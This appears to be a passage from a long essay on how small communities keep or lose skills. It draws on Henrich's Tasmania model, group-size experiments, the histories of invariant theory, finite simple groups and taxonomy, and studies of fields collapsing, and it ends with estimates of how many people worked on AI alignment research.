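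*Linking Observed Learning Patterns to the Evolution of Cultural Complexity* (Bell 2015) reports some of the few data that bear on the choice of curve, from a study of women in Tonga who were learning an unfamiliar weaving technique. According to Henrich and colleagues, the weavers' skills fitted a Gumbel distribution, and Bell's estimates of α and β suggested that skill could plausibly decline if the instructors were not good enough. But α and β depend on the skill and how it is taught, so the values for weaving cannot give a threshold for growing crystals or proving theorems.

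### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain the history of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the Australian mainland between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Europeans who arrived 10,000 years later found about 4,000 people with some 24 kinds of tools. People on the mainland had hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing nets and barbed spears.

Henrich argued that isolation had shrunk the pool of people who could learn from one another. Perhaps 800 Tasmanians were learning any one skill, after allowing for children, older people and the division of work between the sexes. The model predicts that such a loss of contact would harm only the hardest skills. A skill with an α/β of 8 has an N* of about 1,670, so it starts to decline if the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000. A skill with a ratio of 5 keeps improving, though more slowly.

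Some of the archaeological record fits this prediction. At a site called Rocky Cape, stone tools outnumbered bone tools three to one 7,000 years ago and fifteen to one 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools, meanwhile, became smaller and finer. Fish bones also disappear, although one archaeologist has argued that the earlier ones came from the stomachs of butchered seals.

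Climate alone does not explain Tasmania's small toolkit. Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, is colder, yet its inhabitants had bows, seal nets, fishing spears and sewn clothing. Tierra del Fuego had at least twice as many people as Tasmania, and they stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

Critics disputed both the model and the history. According to *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, the anthropologist Dwight Read pointed to small populations that maintained highly complex technologies. Henrich (2006) replied, among other things, that "skill" in the model includes knowledge as well as dexterity. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2019) argues that the model works only if the best people have implausibly high skill. It favors risk as the explanation for elaborate tools, since extra parts make a tool more effective.

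The most damaging objection is that the Tasmanians lost an easy skill and kept harder ones, whereas the model predicts that the hardest skills should go first. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argue that bone points are the only type of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points were easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make.

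Henrich and colleagues replied that little in the theory depended on Tasmania, and they left discussion of it to a separate paper. They did suggest considering the whole set of techniques that a tool belongs to. Henrich had argued in 2004 that people probably used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing, so a simple object may have been part of a difficult craft. Even so, Tasmania is weak evidence for the model while archaeologists disagree about whether there was any general decline.

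Comparisons between societies have not settled the matter either. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, such as environmental risk. Only two found that larger populations had more complex tools. Henrich and colleagues object that three of the six negative results used the same or very similar data, and that another came from a study with no empirical test. They also say the count leaves out eight relevant studies, some on languages and innovation in cities. Farming societies seem to fit the theory better than hunter-gatherers do. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues compared 40 farming and herding societies and found that the larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits (*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, 2013).

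Henrich and colleagues' main defence is that N means the number of people who share information, while most of the negative studies used census figures. The distinction is fair, and it applies to research too, since a worldwide specialty can contain groups that never exchange students. But it makes the theory hard to refute with historical data, because almost any failed prediction could be due to unrecorded contacts.

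### Groups in the laboratory

Experiments let researchers control who learns from whom. Maxime Derex, then at the University of Montpellier, and coworkers published the best-known test in 2013. They divided 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 to play a computer game for 15 rounds, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. The players watched demonstrations of how to draw two tools, a simple arrowhead that earned little and a complicated fishing net that earned more. Between rounds, they could see the others' scores in their group and study one person's design.

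Small groups were more likely to lose the net. In the last round, over half of the pairs were making only arrowheads, compared with one of the twelve groups of sixteen. Derex's team concluded that larger groups preserve complex skills. Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the same data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and concluded that larger groups performed worse.

The disagreement is about whether to judge the group or its members. *Derex et al. reply* (2014) estimated that a lone player would have an 80 per cent chance of ending up with only the simple tool. The last column of the table shows how many groups would lose the net if each player independently had that chance.

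| Group size | Number of groups | Groups making only arrowheads | Number expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 12 | 1 | 0.3 |

The results were close to those expected. Larger groups kept the ability to make the net mainly because, with more members, it was more likely that at least one would go on making it. The share of individuals who could make the net was somewhat higher in larger groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that larger groups are less likely to lose a skill, but much weaker evidence that each member becomes better at it.

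*Sociality influences cultural complexity*, by Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues, reports two experiments on how the number of teachers affects skill. In both, each "generation" of participants learned from the one before. In the first, people taught one another to use image-editing software. Skill improved over ten generations when participants could learn from five predecessors, but not when they had only one. The second began with people trained to tie difficult knots. Skill declined in both conditions, but faster when learners had only one teacher. The experiments cannot separate the effect of the number of teachers from that of community size because, as *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* explains, the chains with one teacher had one learner per generation and the others had five.

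In two experiments reported in *Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory*, Caldwell and Millen (2010) asked people to build paper planes that flew as far as possible after seeing those of one, two or three predecessors. The planes improved over the generations, but no more in larger groups. But people with several planes to study had less time for each, which could have hidden a benefit of larger groups.

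Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, removed this disadvantage by allowing the same time per plane. Each of the 543 students either worked alone or saw the planes of one, two or four predecessors. Over eight generations, flights became 1.21 metres longer in the chains with one predecessor but hardly changed with two (a gain of 0.22 metres) or four (a loss of 0.23 metres). The larger groups had better planes to copy in the first generation, but people copied them less accurately. Fay and colleagues suggest that four designs were too many to hold in memory.

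Learners in this experiment had to look at every plane, including the bad ones. In the knot-tying experiment they could see everyone's scores, and most chose to watch a single teacher. Having more teachers seems to help when learners can identify a good one and ignore the rest. Researchers can usually choose whom to learn from, but they don't get a score for each possible mentor, and a newcomer may spend a year on a poor method before realizing it is poor.

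People who worked alone in the plane experiment improved by 1.38 metres, as much as those who copied one predecessor, but they each built eight planes instead of one. Practice can therefore make up for a lack of teachers, at least for paper planes. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) compares chains, groups and lone learners because each arrangement changes the balance between copying others and working things out. All of these tasks take far less time to learn than a research method, so the experiments can show how group size might matter but cannot give a minimum size for a specialty.

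### Who gets to learn from the expert

In Henrich's main model, every learner can find and learn from the best practitioner. Vaesen and colleagues reply that in small-scale societies, people mostly learn from their parents. They report that population size had no effect on skill in simulations where everyone copied a parent or the most common behaviour. When learners copied people at random, population size mattered only within a certain range. Henrich and colleagues answer that people often learn in two stages, first from their parents and later from someone clearly better. They cite Aka foragers in central Africa, who learn from great elephant hunters as well as their families.

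Scientific training often follows the same two stages. A doctoral student first learns the supervisor's methods, then may visit another laboratory or take a postdoctoral post with a leading expert. Henrich found that the threshold stays the same when some learners copy only their parents, but in that version of the model they copy without any loss. If students lose as much when they learn from an ordinary supervisor as from an expert, the skill depends on those who learn from the best practitioner. When α/β is 3, about 11 students must learn from that expert. If only a quarter of students do, the community may need as many as 45 learners.

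Sending everyone to one teacher also has a drawback, because it can reduce the variety of cultural traits in a community. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* applies the geneticists' measure of effective population size to such traits. The measure can be much lower when one teacher has many pupils or a few people have most of the connections in a network. It tends to be higher when a network has tight clusters with a few links between them. It tracks variety and not quality, so it doesn't contradict Henrich, whose learners all gain by copying the right person. But with less variety, a community has fewer alternatives if the famous expert turns out to be wrong.

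Partly separate groups can also develop different methods, which migrants in the model in *Greater than the sum of its parts* combine into innovations that neither group had. When something is hard to learn, repeated contact between two people may matter more than wide connections. *Simpler grammar, larger vocabulary*, a model of language change, finds that small communities favour innovations that are hard to learn because the same people meet repeatedly. For a difficult laboratory technique, one long visit may therefore help more than a dozen conferences.

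Experts may also withhold their know-how, because sharing a valuable technique may help a rival who gives nothing back. *From information free riding to information sharing* (2025) adds this problem to models of cultural learning. Sharing can still spread if people help their relatives, choose partners who share, or belong to groups that outcompete more secretive ones. Partner choice seems most relevant to researchers, who can refuse to work with a colleague who hides methods. A specialty with twenty experts who compete for the same prize may have a smaller effective N than one with eight who visit one another's laboratories.

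### What books, code and practice change

In the model, each generation learns only from the living. Researchers can also learn from records left by people who died long ago, so a few bad decades need not erase an earlier achievement. Even a poor record can help. As Henrich and colleagues recount, the Tongan weaving technique had impressed Captain Cook's expedition but disappeared after European contact. Weavers later began to reconstruct it from a tattered specimen in a museum.

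A record helps more when it shows how the work was done. In one experiment, *The foundations of the human cultural niche* compared people who could see only others' finished items with people who could also see which resources went into them. Those with the full recipe could easily reproduce an item, while the others had to infer the missing steps. A paper that reports a result without its method is like the finished item, whereas working code with its data is closer to the recipe. Code can greatly lower α for a routine calculation, but it helps less with judgement, such as deciding which strange result is worth a month's work.

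Live teaching matters most for the hardest tasks. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* tested three ways to learn a knot: from the finished knot, from the stages of tying it, or from an experienced person who could respond to the learner. A teacher helped with the most complex knots but not with simpler ones. Good documents may therefore preserve most of a method but leave out a small, tacit part that only a few people know.

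Practice and specialisation also weaken the link between headcount and skill. Vaesen and colleagues criticise Henrich for treating ability as fixed. People improve with practice, they argue, so a shrinking community can make up for losing its most gifted members by training longer. They add that specialists can master harder tasks even though fewer people learn each one. Science relies heavily on both practice and specialisation. A doctoral student may spend four years on one instrument, and three such students may preserve the skill of using it better than three hundred people who each try it for a day.

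Many researchers can also test their own work. If an instrument gives the wrong value for a known sample, the student can see the error and keep adjusting the instrument. Henrich accepts that when individuals can improve a simple skill by trial and error, the typical learner may end up better than the teacher. In that case α is negative, and the threshold is no higher than a single learner. Learners are less likely to surpass their teachers where feedback is slow or ambiguous, as it is in learning to choose research problems.

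These differences mostly make researchers less likely to lose a skill than the people in Henrich's model, but the growth of knowledge makes them more likely to. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* cites a model by Alex Mesoudi in which some skills are harder to learn than others. If each generation adds to what the next must learn, newcomers have less time for any one technique, and they may drop an old one even if it is well documented.

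### The rarest skill

Whether a partial loss of skill matters depends on whether the method still works without the lost part. Vaesen and colleagues imagine a community that becomes slightly worse at fishing with nets but can carry on, catching 90 fish a day instead of 100. Henrich and colleagues reply with the example of a bow, which is useless to people who have forgotten how to make bowstrings, however well they shape the wood. Many experiments also fail if one step is missing. A team that can build the detector and analyse the data but cannot prepare the sample will get no result.

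Henrich's formula follows one skill at a time, so it doesn't show whether a specialty has every skill it needs. A simple calculation does. Suppose that the work requires ten skills, and each member has a 0.3 probability of having any given one. The probability that nobody in a group of n people has a particular skill is 0.7ⁿ. The probability that the group covers all ten is

(1 − 0.7ⁿ)¹⁰.

A group of five has all ten skills among its members with probability 0.16, and a group of fifteen with probability 0.95, though the average member has only three of the skills in both cases. The table also gives the probabilities if every skill needs two holders, or if one of the ten is rare and each member has it with a probability of only 0.05.

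| Members | At least one holder of every skill | At least two holders of every skill | At least one holder of every skill, if one skill is rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.16 | under 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 15 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| 30 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.79 |

A single rare skill greatly increases the number of people a specialty needs if it recruits at random. Fifteen people are enough for a 95 per cent chance of covering ten ordinary skills, but it takes about 59 to have the same chance of including anyone with the rare one. Teaching the rare skill to one existing member would be more efficient than recruiting that many people.

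Coverage also depends on where people trained, because members of one laboratory tend to know the same things. If the fifteen people come from five laboratories, and the three from each laboratory have identical skills, the group covers no more skills than five independent people would. The probability of having all ten skills then falls from 0.95 to 0.16.

N in Henrich's model should likewise count the people learning a particular skill, not everyone in the specialty. If a specialty has three hundred members but only three students learning to prepare its samples, N for that skill is 3. In the model, three learners can maintain the skill only if each has at least a 17 per cent chance of surpassing the best teacher.

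Suppose only one person in a specialty can prepare the samples, and that person has a 20 per cent chance of leaving within five years without teaching anyone. The specialty then has a 20 per cent chance of losing the skill, whether it has 15 members or 300. If a second person learns the skill and has the same, independent chance of leaving, the risk falls to 4 per cent.

The risk also depends on whether the two experts work at the same institute. With an added 5 per cent chance that any given institute will close within the same five years and its staff will leave the field, the risk of losing the skill is about 9 per cent if both experts work at one institute and about 6 per cent if they work at separate institutes that close independently.

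## Research specialties that formed, shrank or died out

Scholars who study science often put the size of a working specialty at about a hundred people. That figure describes a typical community, or the most colleagues one person can keep up with, rather than the minimum a specialty needs. The histories of specialties that shrank are a better guide to the dangers of being small. In two well-known mathematical cases, the specialty shrank after its main problem seemed to be solved, and its small size then made skills easier to lose and unfinished work harder to complete.

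### About a hundred people

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price described "invisible colleges", informal groups of scientists who work on the same problems in different places and exchange results before publication. Price put the upper limit on their size at about a hundred because that was roughly how many colleagues a scientist could deal with personally. A field with a thousand members can still do well by dividing into ten such groups.

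Thomas Kuhn gave a similar figure, about a hundred members for a typical community, in the postscript to the 1970 edition of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, adding that some communities are much smaller. He suggested identifying communities by who attends the same conferences, who receives drafts before publication and who cites whom. But his figure was an informed guess, not the result of such a count.

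Sociologists who reconstructed particular groups found smaller ones. In *Coherent Social Groups in Scientific Change* (1972), Belver Griffith and Nicholas Mullins compared several close-knit groups that had changed their fields, and found that they had recognised leaders, a geographical centre and a short period of intense activity. Mullins's *Theories and Theory Groups in Contemporary American Sociology* (1973) traced who had taught whom and who had worked and published together. In his account, scattered individuals first form a loose network, then tight clusters of teachers and students in a few places, and finally an established specialty.

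These studies mostly describe groups that succeeded. If a cluster of the same size broke up after five years, it probably left few traces, so the studies cannot show the minimum size a group needs to survive. They do show that a specialty can start with far fewer than a hundred people.

### Invariant theory

The most famous "death" of a mathematical specialty is that of invariant theory. An invariant is a combination of an expression's coefficients that stays the same under all substitutions like replacing x with x + y, apart from a factor that depends only on the substitution. For expressions of the form ax² + 2bxy + cy², b² − ac is an invariant. In x² − y², a is 1, b is 0 and c is −1, so b² − ac is 1. Replacing x with x + y gives x² + 2xy, which has different coefficients, but b² − ac is still 1.

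Encyclopaedia Italiana's *Invariant Theory* (2003) dates the start of the field to the 1840s, when George Boole published the first examples of invariants in England and Arthur Cayley began to calculate more. Cayley and James Joseph Sylvester wanted to find, for each kind of expression, a small set of invariants from which all the others followed. German mathematicians shared this aim but developed a "symbolic method", a compact notation that treats a complicated expression as if it were a power of a simple one. Paul Gordan used this method to prove in 1868 that a finite set is always enough for expressions in two variables.

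Invariant theory probably had a few dozen leading figures over about a century, with fewer active at any one time. In *What is invariant theory, really?*, Rota (2001) names eighteen in Germany, France, Italy and America, and remarks that few international communities have felt so united by one ideal for so long. Britain had at least eight, from Cayley to Herbert Turnbull, who died in 1961.

Between 1888 and 1890, David Hilbert extended Gordan's result to any number of variables. His proof showed that a finite set must exist but not how to find it, and Gordan, one of the referees, had serious doubts about it. In 1893 Hilbert published a more constructive proof, announced that the subject's main tasks were complete, and stopped working on it. By the turn of the century, far fewer mathematicians were studying invariants.

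In *The Last Invariant Theorists* (1967), Charles Fisher used the biographies of mathematicians in Britain, America and Germany to look for a social explanation for the death of invariant theory. Fisher thought the field died as much from a lack of successors as from Hilbert's results.

The three countries offered different opportunities to train successors. British universities had no PhD until 1917, so Cayley and Sylvester could not train doctoral students at home. Alfred Young, one of the ablest in the later British group, spent about thirty years as a parish priest. In America, Sylvester taught doctoral students at Johns Hopkins University but returned to England after seven years. Leonard Dickson later supervised more than sixty doctorates at Chicago, most of them on other subjects.

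In Germany, Gordan supervised the thesis of Emmy Noether, who soon left invariant theory and became a founder of modern abstract algebra. Hilbert supervised dozens of doctorates after leaving the subject. Hilbert and Dickson together had more than a hundred students, but very few of them count towards the field's replacement number.

Fisher points out that a small group of mathematicians is more likely to drift apart than a small group of physicists. A new physics professor will probably work on something close to their predecessor's subject, while a new mathematics professor may work on something entirely different. A mathematical specialty can therefore lose a post even if the university fills the vacancy at once. Fisher also observes that scientists seldom think about creating successors unless their specialty is growing, declining or under attack.

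The lack of successors may itself have resulted partly from Hilbert's work, because a student who heard that the main problem was solved had a good reason to choose another. The subject declined in all three countries, including Germany, where doctoral training was strong. Hilbert's proof therefore seems more likely than poor training to have caused the initial fall in numbers, though poor training may explain why so few people were left to develop what remained.

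Mathematicians and historians have also questioned whether invariant theory died at all. A reviewer of Fisher's earlier paper, *The death of a mathematical theory* (1966), complained that it never compared invariant theory with other old subjects. The calculus of seventy years earlier had become unsatisfactory, the calculus of variations had become part of a larger theory, and analytic number theory had exhausted its methods for the moment, so calling all three "dead" would hide the differences between them. Much of invariant theory had also become part of other subjects, and the reviewer thought only the symbolic method had really been forgotten.

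That criticism is fair, but it largely doesn't affect Fisher's explanation, since he left the sociology for the sequel to his 1966 paper. Encyclopaedia Italiana also corrects the story, noting that later writers often accepted Hilbert's own verdict on the subject, although research on invariants never stopped completely. Eduard Study published a textbook that defended the older calculations against Hilbert's abstract approach. Hilbert's list of 23 problems in 1900 also included one on invariants. Few people worked on it until the 1950s, when mathematicians found a case that has no finite set of the kind Hilbert had hoped for.

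The revival that followed shows how much knowledge a small group can fail to pass on. In *The Invariant Theory of Binary Forms*, Kung and Rota (1984) set out to restore the theory of expressions in two variables. They found that even its most polished parts had gaps, and that readers generations later could not easily tell a proved result from a likely guess. They made the symbolic notation rigorous but could not do the same for the old proofs, so most of their proofs were new.

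Some of the missing proofs may never have existed in a rigorous form, so lost skill is only part of the explanation. Kung and Rota note that nineteenth-century mathematicians did not exploit one useful device because the symbolic method lacked rigour. The mathematicians who revived the theory had tools from modern algebra and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) that Cayley and Gordan did not have. In 1900 Young invented a way of arranging symbols in tables, and he was still improving it in 1928, thirty-five years after Hilbert declared the main work finished. Kung and Rota used these tables to prove one of the theory's basic theorems, an application that Young had missed.

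A few ideas also passed from person to person. In 1882 Sylvester named certain invariants "perpetuants", a word that later almost disappeared from mathematical papers. More than a century after Sylvester, mathematicians who had first heard the word from Gian-Carlo Rota gave an explicit minimal set of these invariants.

### The classification of finite simple groups

Invariant theory lost its central problem when one person solved it. More than a hundred mathematicians took about thirty years to classify the finite simple groups, and once they had succeeded, young mathematicians had little reason to join them.

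In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that can follow one another, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. All finite groups are built from finite simple groups, much as whole numbers are products of primes. The classification theorem lists every finite simple group. Each belongs to one of three infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the largest of which is called the Monster.

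In 1954 the mathematician Richard Brauer told an international congress that the theory of finite groups had been stagnating, and hoped to attract new interest. *Big mathematics*, by Remmert and Waldecker, describes how the subject then grew. Chicago held a special year on group theory in 1960–61, which brought many of the central figures together. Princeton held another in 1968–69 with $133,500 from the US Air Force (about $1.3 million in 2025 prices). Small conferences were much cheaper, and an important one in Duluth, Minnesota, cost the National Science Foundation $8,700 in 1976.

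Daniel Gorenstein of Rutgers University presented a plan for the whole proof in 1972. It divided the problem into cases and showed which ones other mathematicians had already dealt with and where he expected difficulties. A newcomer could pick one case without mastering everything else, and many people joined by writing a doctoral thesis on part of the problem. Most of the work was done within four years, although Remmert and Waldecker report that people at first thought the plan was good but completely unrealistic.

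Mathematicians classifying the finite simple groups could see that their work was coming to an end. After the Duluth conference in 1976, Jon Alperin wrote to a colleague that "the ball game is over". Gorenstein announced the proof in 1981. The proof filled between 10,000 and 15,000 pages in about 500 articles, some of which relied on unpublished work.

The announcement was premature because one case, the "quasithin" groups, had been only partially treated, in unpublished work. Filling the gap was difficult, and Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith did not publish a solution until 2004, 23 years after the announcement. By then, most young mathematicians regarded the theorem as finished and used it without studying its proof.

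A community that stops recruiting can shrink quickly. Suppose a hundred people have thirty-year careers, with their ages evenly spread, and none of them trains a successor after 1981. About 67 would remain in 1991, 33 in 2001 and none in 2011. In practice some people work much longer. Michael Aschbacher, Richard Lyons, Stephen Smith and Ronald Solomon, who had written a 350-page outline of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, were between 66 and 71 in 2015. Solomon thought that nobody might have read the whole proof, and the four may have been the only people alive who understood it.

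Gorenstein and Lyons had begun planning a shorter, more orderly proof soon after the announcement, and recruited Solomon in 1982. Solomon's 2018 progress report, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, describes slow work by very few people. Gorenstein died in 1992. Six volumes appeared between 1994 and 2005, but the seventh did not appear until 2018. Solomon expected twelve in all and hoped to finish by 2023, but the project had reached only its tenth volume that year.

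The volumes that were published or in draft by 2018 had six authors, including Gorenstein. Another was Inna Capdeboscq, a younger mathematician who became interested in group theory after taking one of Solomon's classes. Others have little incentive to follow her, because a young mathematician may get less credit for spending ten years rewriting a known result than for proving a modest new one.

The project also needs people skilled in the methods that produced the classification theorem. Most other group theorists now have little reason to learn these methods, because they routinely use the theorem itself to solve problems. The people rewriting its proof cannot do this, because their argument would be circular. For example, Solomon describes a statement that would help with one of the remaining cases. It follows from a later theorem by Ramón Flores and Richard Foote, but their proof relies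 on the classification, so Solomon's team would need a different one.

Computers can preserve part of what the experts know. In 2012, after six years of work, a team led by Georges Gonthier finished a machine-checked proof of the odd order theorem, an early result by Walter Feit and John Thompson on which the classification of finite simple groups depends. Such a proof removes doubts about gaps, which were a large part of the ageing experts' worry. It helps less with understanding why the proof takes the route it does, or with adapting its methods to a new problem.

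Finite group theory continues, but the specialty devoted to proving the classification of finite simple groups shrank. Many of its members or students could apply the result elsewhere. The decline put the proof at risk, because mathematicians who rely on a theorem need at least a few people who can explain it and repair any mistakes.

### Taxonomy

Taxonomists, who describe, name and classify species, have far more work than they can complete. Most specialise in a small group of organisms, such as one family of beetles. A group with only one specialist, or none, is called an "orphan group". If a group's only specialist retires or dies, there may be nobody left who can identify its species reliably.

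In *Biological identifications through DNA barcodes* (2003), Paul Hebert and colleagues estimated that identifying all species by their appearance would require a permanent community of 15,000 taxonomists. They assumed that there are 10 to 15 million species and that few taxonomists can reliably identify more than 0.01 per cent of them.

Even a community of 15,000 taxonomists would have little room for losses. If each person covers 0.01 per cent of species, 10,000 people could cover every species once, provided their work didn't overlap. With 15,000, each species would have at most one and a half specialists on average, and giving every species two would take at least 20,000. In practice, many taxonomists choose the same popular groups, so other groups would still have nobody.

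The number of taxonomists is not clearly falling. *The population ecology and social behaviour of taxonomists* (2011), by Lucas Joppa, David Roberts and Stuart Pimm, found that the number of people describing new species had grown over the decades in several groups of plants and animals. Sven Bacher replied in *Still not enough taxonomists* (2012). The trend is hard to judge partly because it is unclear who should count as a taxonomist. If five people co-author the description of a new wasp, perhaps only one can identify other wasps of the same family, while the rest collected specimens or analysed DNA. The total can also rise while a group of organisms loses its last specialist.

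Counting paid posts can also miss many of the people who work in a specialty. *New species in the Old World* (Fontaine and colleagues, 2012) found that more than 770 new species of European land and freshwater animals had been described each year since the 1950s, over 60 per cent of them by people who were not professional taxonomists. Amateurs and retired staff can therefore keep a specialty active without any paid posts. But they seldom supervise doctoral students, so a specialty that depends on them may have many active researchers and still train few successors.

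Hebert and colleagues proposed DNA barcodes as a way around the shortage. A laboratory reads a short, standard stretch of DNA from a specimen and compares it with a library of sequences from known species. A technician can then identify a larva or a fragment of an insect that even a specialist might not recognise, and the same equipment works for beetles and fish.

DNA barcodes are a good substitute for specialists in routine identification, but experts have to build the reference library. Suppose a beetle family has 400 species and the library covers 300. A specimen from one of the other 100 will match nothing, or will seem closest to the wrong species. Someone must then decide whether it belongs to a known species missing from the library or to a new one. Closely related species can also share a barcode. DNA methods reduce the number of specialists needed, but if a family has no specialist,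 the library may fill up with unnamed or wrongly named sequences from that family that nobody can identify or correct.

### Thousands of fields at once

Famous cases are a biased sample because people tend to write about specialties that were once important. Publication databases can track many fields at once, but they usually count papers or citations instead of researchers.

Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, used about 1.5 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv by 2018. Authors assign their arXiv papers to fields, of which there were 175. Singh and colleagues calculated each field's share of all arXiv papers in each year. They then looked for a common pattern in the 72 fields that had at least ten years of data and a single peak, with at least three years of data on either side of it.

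The shares of 66 of the 72 fields rose and fell along Gumbel curves, the lopsided bell shape that Henrich used for skill. The curves differed only in height, timing and width. A Gumbel curve falls more slowly than it rises, with about 63 per cent of the total coming after the peak, so researchers usually have time to notice their field's decline.

A field's share of papers can fall without the field shrinking. The number of papers on the server doubled every six years, so a field whose share halved in that time still published as many papers as before. Singh and colleagues included only fields with a single peak, which left out any field that declined and then revived, as invariant theory did. Their results therefore describe how a field rises and falls, but can't be used to estimate how often a declining field recovers.

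They also found that papers from a field's earliest years had two authors on average, compared with 4.5 in its late decline. The early authors worked in about 17 fields over their careers, compared with 8 for those who published during the field's late decline. On average, the early authors were 8 per cent of the way through their own publication records, compared with 60 per cent for the later group.

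That last difference suggests that declining fields attract fewer newcomers, but part of it may arise because the records stop in 2018. A young researcher who published in 2017 had little time to add more papers, and so would appear to be near the end of a career. Late stages of a field tend to fall in later years, so the cutoff makes their authors look older than they are. Counting first-time authors in each field would be a better test of recruitment.

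Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2025), in *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse*, looked for sudden declines in 28,504 small subfields of biomedicine. Like Azoulay and colleagues, they built each subfield around one article by an eminent scientist. They counted a subfield as collapsed if its yearly citations fell over two years by an extreme amount compared with its own history and did not recover. Of the subfields, 4,480 (16 per cent) met this definition.

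One study examined whether a subfield's ideas had spread beyond the people who produced them. It used co-authorship records to map papers, placing them closer together when the people who wrote them work together. If most citations to a subfield come from nearby papers, its ideas have not spread far. A second map did the same for research topics.

Subfields whose ideas stayed within a close circle were more likely to collapse. Twenty years after their founding article, 77.5 per cent of subfields in the lowest tenth for social spread had avoided a collapse, compared with 90.9 per cent in the highest tenth. After allowing for age, size, citations and other factors, subfields with social spread one standard deviation below average had 74 per cent higher odds of collapsing in a given year than those one standard deviation above. Spread among people predicted collapse better than spread among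 topics.

A 2002 paper by Piero Anversa's group on repairing the heart with stem cells received more than half of its 887 citations within about five years. Other researchers could not replicate the group's experiments, and in 2018 Harvard Medical School and one of its hospitals recommended retracting more than thirty of the group's papers because they contained false data. The scandal also harmed researchers who had studied heart repair more carefully. A 2000 paper on cancer immunotherapy received only 12 per cent of its citations in the first five years, but its ideas spread to many other groups and the work led to a Nobel Prize.

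Kang and colleagues suggest that close-knit groups share assumptions, methods and equipment, so their findings are less likely to hold up when others test them. If the findings are wrong, a collapse may be good for science, since people have stopped relying on a mistake. But some correct findings, like the design of the TEA laser, also fail to spread because they depend on tacit skill. Readers cannot tell from citation patterns whether a result is false or is true but hard to reproduce without visiting a lab that has done it.

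Small size does not seem to explain the collapses. Among subfields with the same number of citations, those with more papers were more likely to collapse. This is weak evidence that large size itself raises the risk, because the subfields with more papers also had fewer citations per paper and may have been less useful. The death of an eminent scientist also had no clear effect on the risk, which fits the finding by Azoulay and colleagues that outsiders often move into a field after a star dies.

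Funders can also keep paying for research after most other scientists have lost interest in it. The number of new grants mentioned in a subfield's papers peaked about seven years before its collapse, but papers in more than 80 per cent of collapsed subfields still acknowledged at least one new grant afterwards. People who were publishing in a subfield just before it collapsed published less over the next ten years than those who had entered earlier. The earlier entrants may simply have been better established, but the result gives newcomers a reason to avoid a specialty that looks fragile.

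### Did small size cause the decline?

A small specialty can grow if it has good problems and posts for its students. Every specialty starts small, so new ones could hardly form if small size were enough to cause decline. Invariant theory began with a handful of people in the 1840s, and the theory of finite groups recovered from the stagnation that Brauer described in 1954. Both had attractive open problems, and group theory also had funding for meetings.

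The order of events in the two mathematical cases also suggests that small size was not the original cause of decline. Invariant theorists became scarce after Hilbert's proofs, and the classification project lost recruits after its members believed the classification was complete. Because few specialists remained, the quasithin gap stayed open for decades, and the symbolic method went out of use before anyone had made it rigorous. Both specialties might have declined even with a few more active researchers, but those researchers could have left a more complete record.

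Taxonomy is different because a specialty can be small without ever having had a boom. If a museum replaces the only expert on a family of mites with an expert on something else, the specialty dies out partly because it was so small, since no colleague elsewhere can train a successor. The same decision would matter much less in a specialty of forty people.

These cases cannot rule out that many specialties die simply because they are small. A specialty that never had more than six members, and whose last member retired without students, might leave only a few dozen forgotten papers. Historians would be unlikely to notice it, and databases might never have a label for it.

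A specialty can decline without loss when other subjects have absorbed its useful results and methods, as happened to much of invariant theory, because few people then need to keep working under the old name. The loss is greater when others still depend on work that only the specialists can do. For example, ecologists who count insects in a river still need taxonomists to identify the species, and a DNA barcode library with the wrong name on a sequence will misidentify every specimen that matches it.

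## How large AI alignment agendas are and how they train newcomers

AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend, consists of many agendas, which are research programmes with their own problems, assumptions and methods. The field has grown quickly, but several theoretical agendas have fewer than ten researchers, and most programmes that train newcomers last only weeks or months.

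### The size of the field

According to the most detailed public count, about 600 full-time equivalents (FTE) worked on technical AI safety research in 2025, compared with an estimate of about 300 in 2022. Another 500 FTE worked on policy, governance and advocacy. AI safety includes alignment and some related work, such as protecting models from attack.

The compiler used an AI search tool to find organisations, then guessed the number of safety researchers at each from its website, staff pages and publications. The technical list included about 70 organisations, ranging from one-person projects to the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 full-time equivalents. A curve fitted to the list rises by 21 per cent a year.

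Readers pointed out that this method counts only people at organisations known for AI safety. It misses academics who don't use the label, and probably many people at Chinese institutes. Some figures for large companies also looked low. The list gave Google DeepMind 30 FTE, but one reader thought its safety team had more than 40 people.

The growth rate is less certain than the total. The compiler assumed that every organisation had always been its present size, so Google DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. This inflates the early totals and makes growth look slower than it was. But the 2025 list includes organisations that the 2022 list missed, so part of the apparent doubling comes from better counting. One reader noticed that revisions kept raising the figures for past years, and inferred that the latest total might also need to rise by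 50 to 100 per cent, to between 900 and 1,200.

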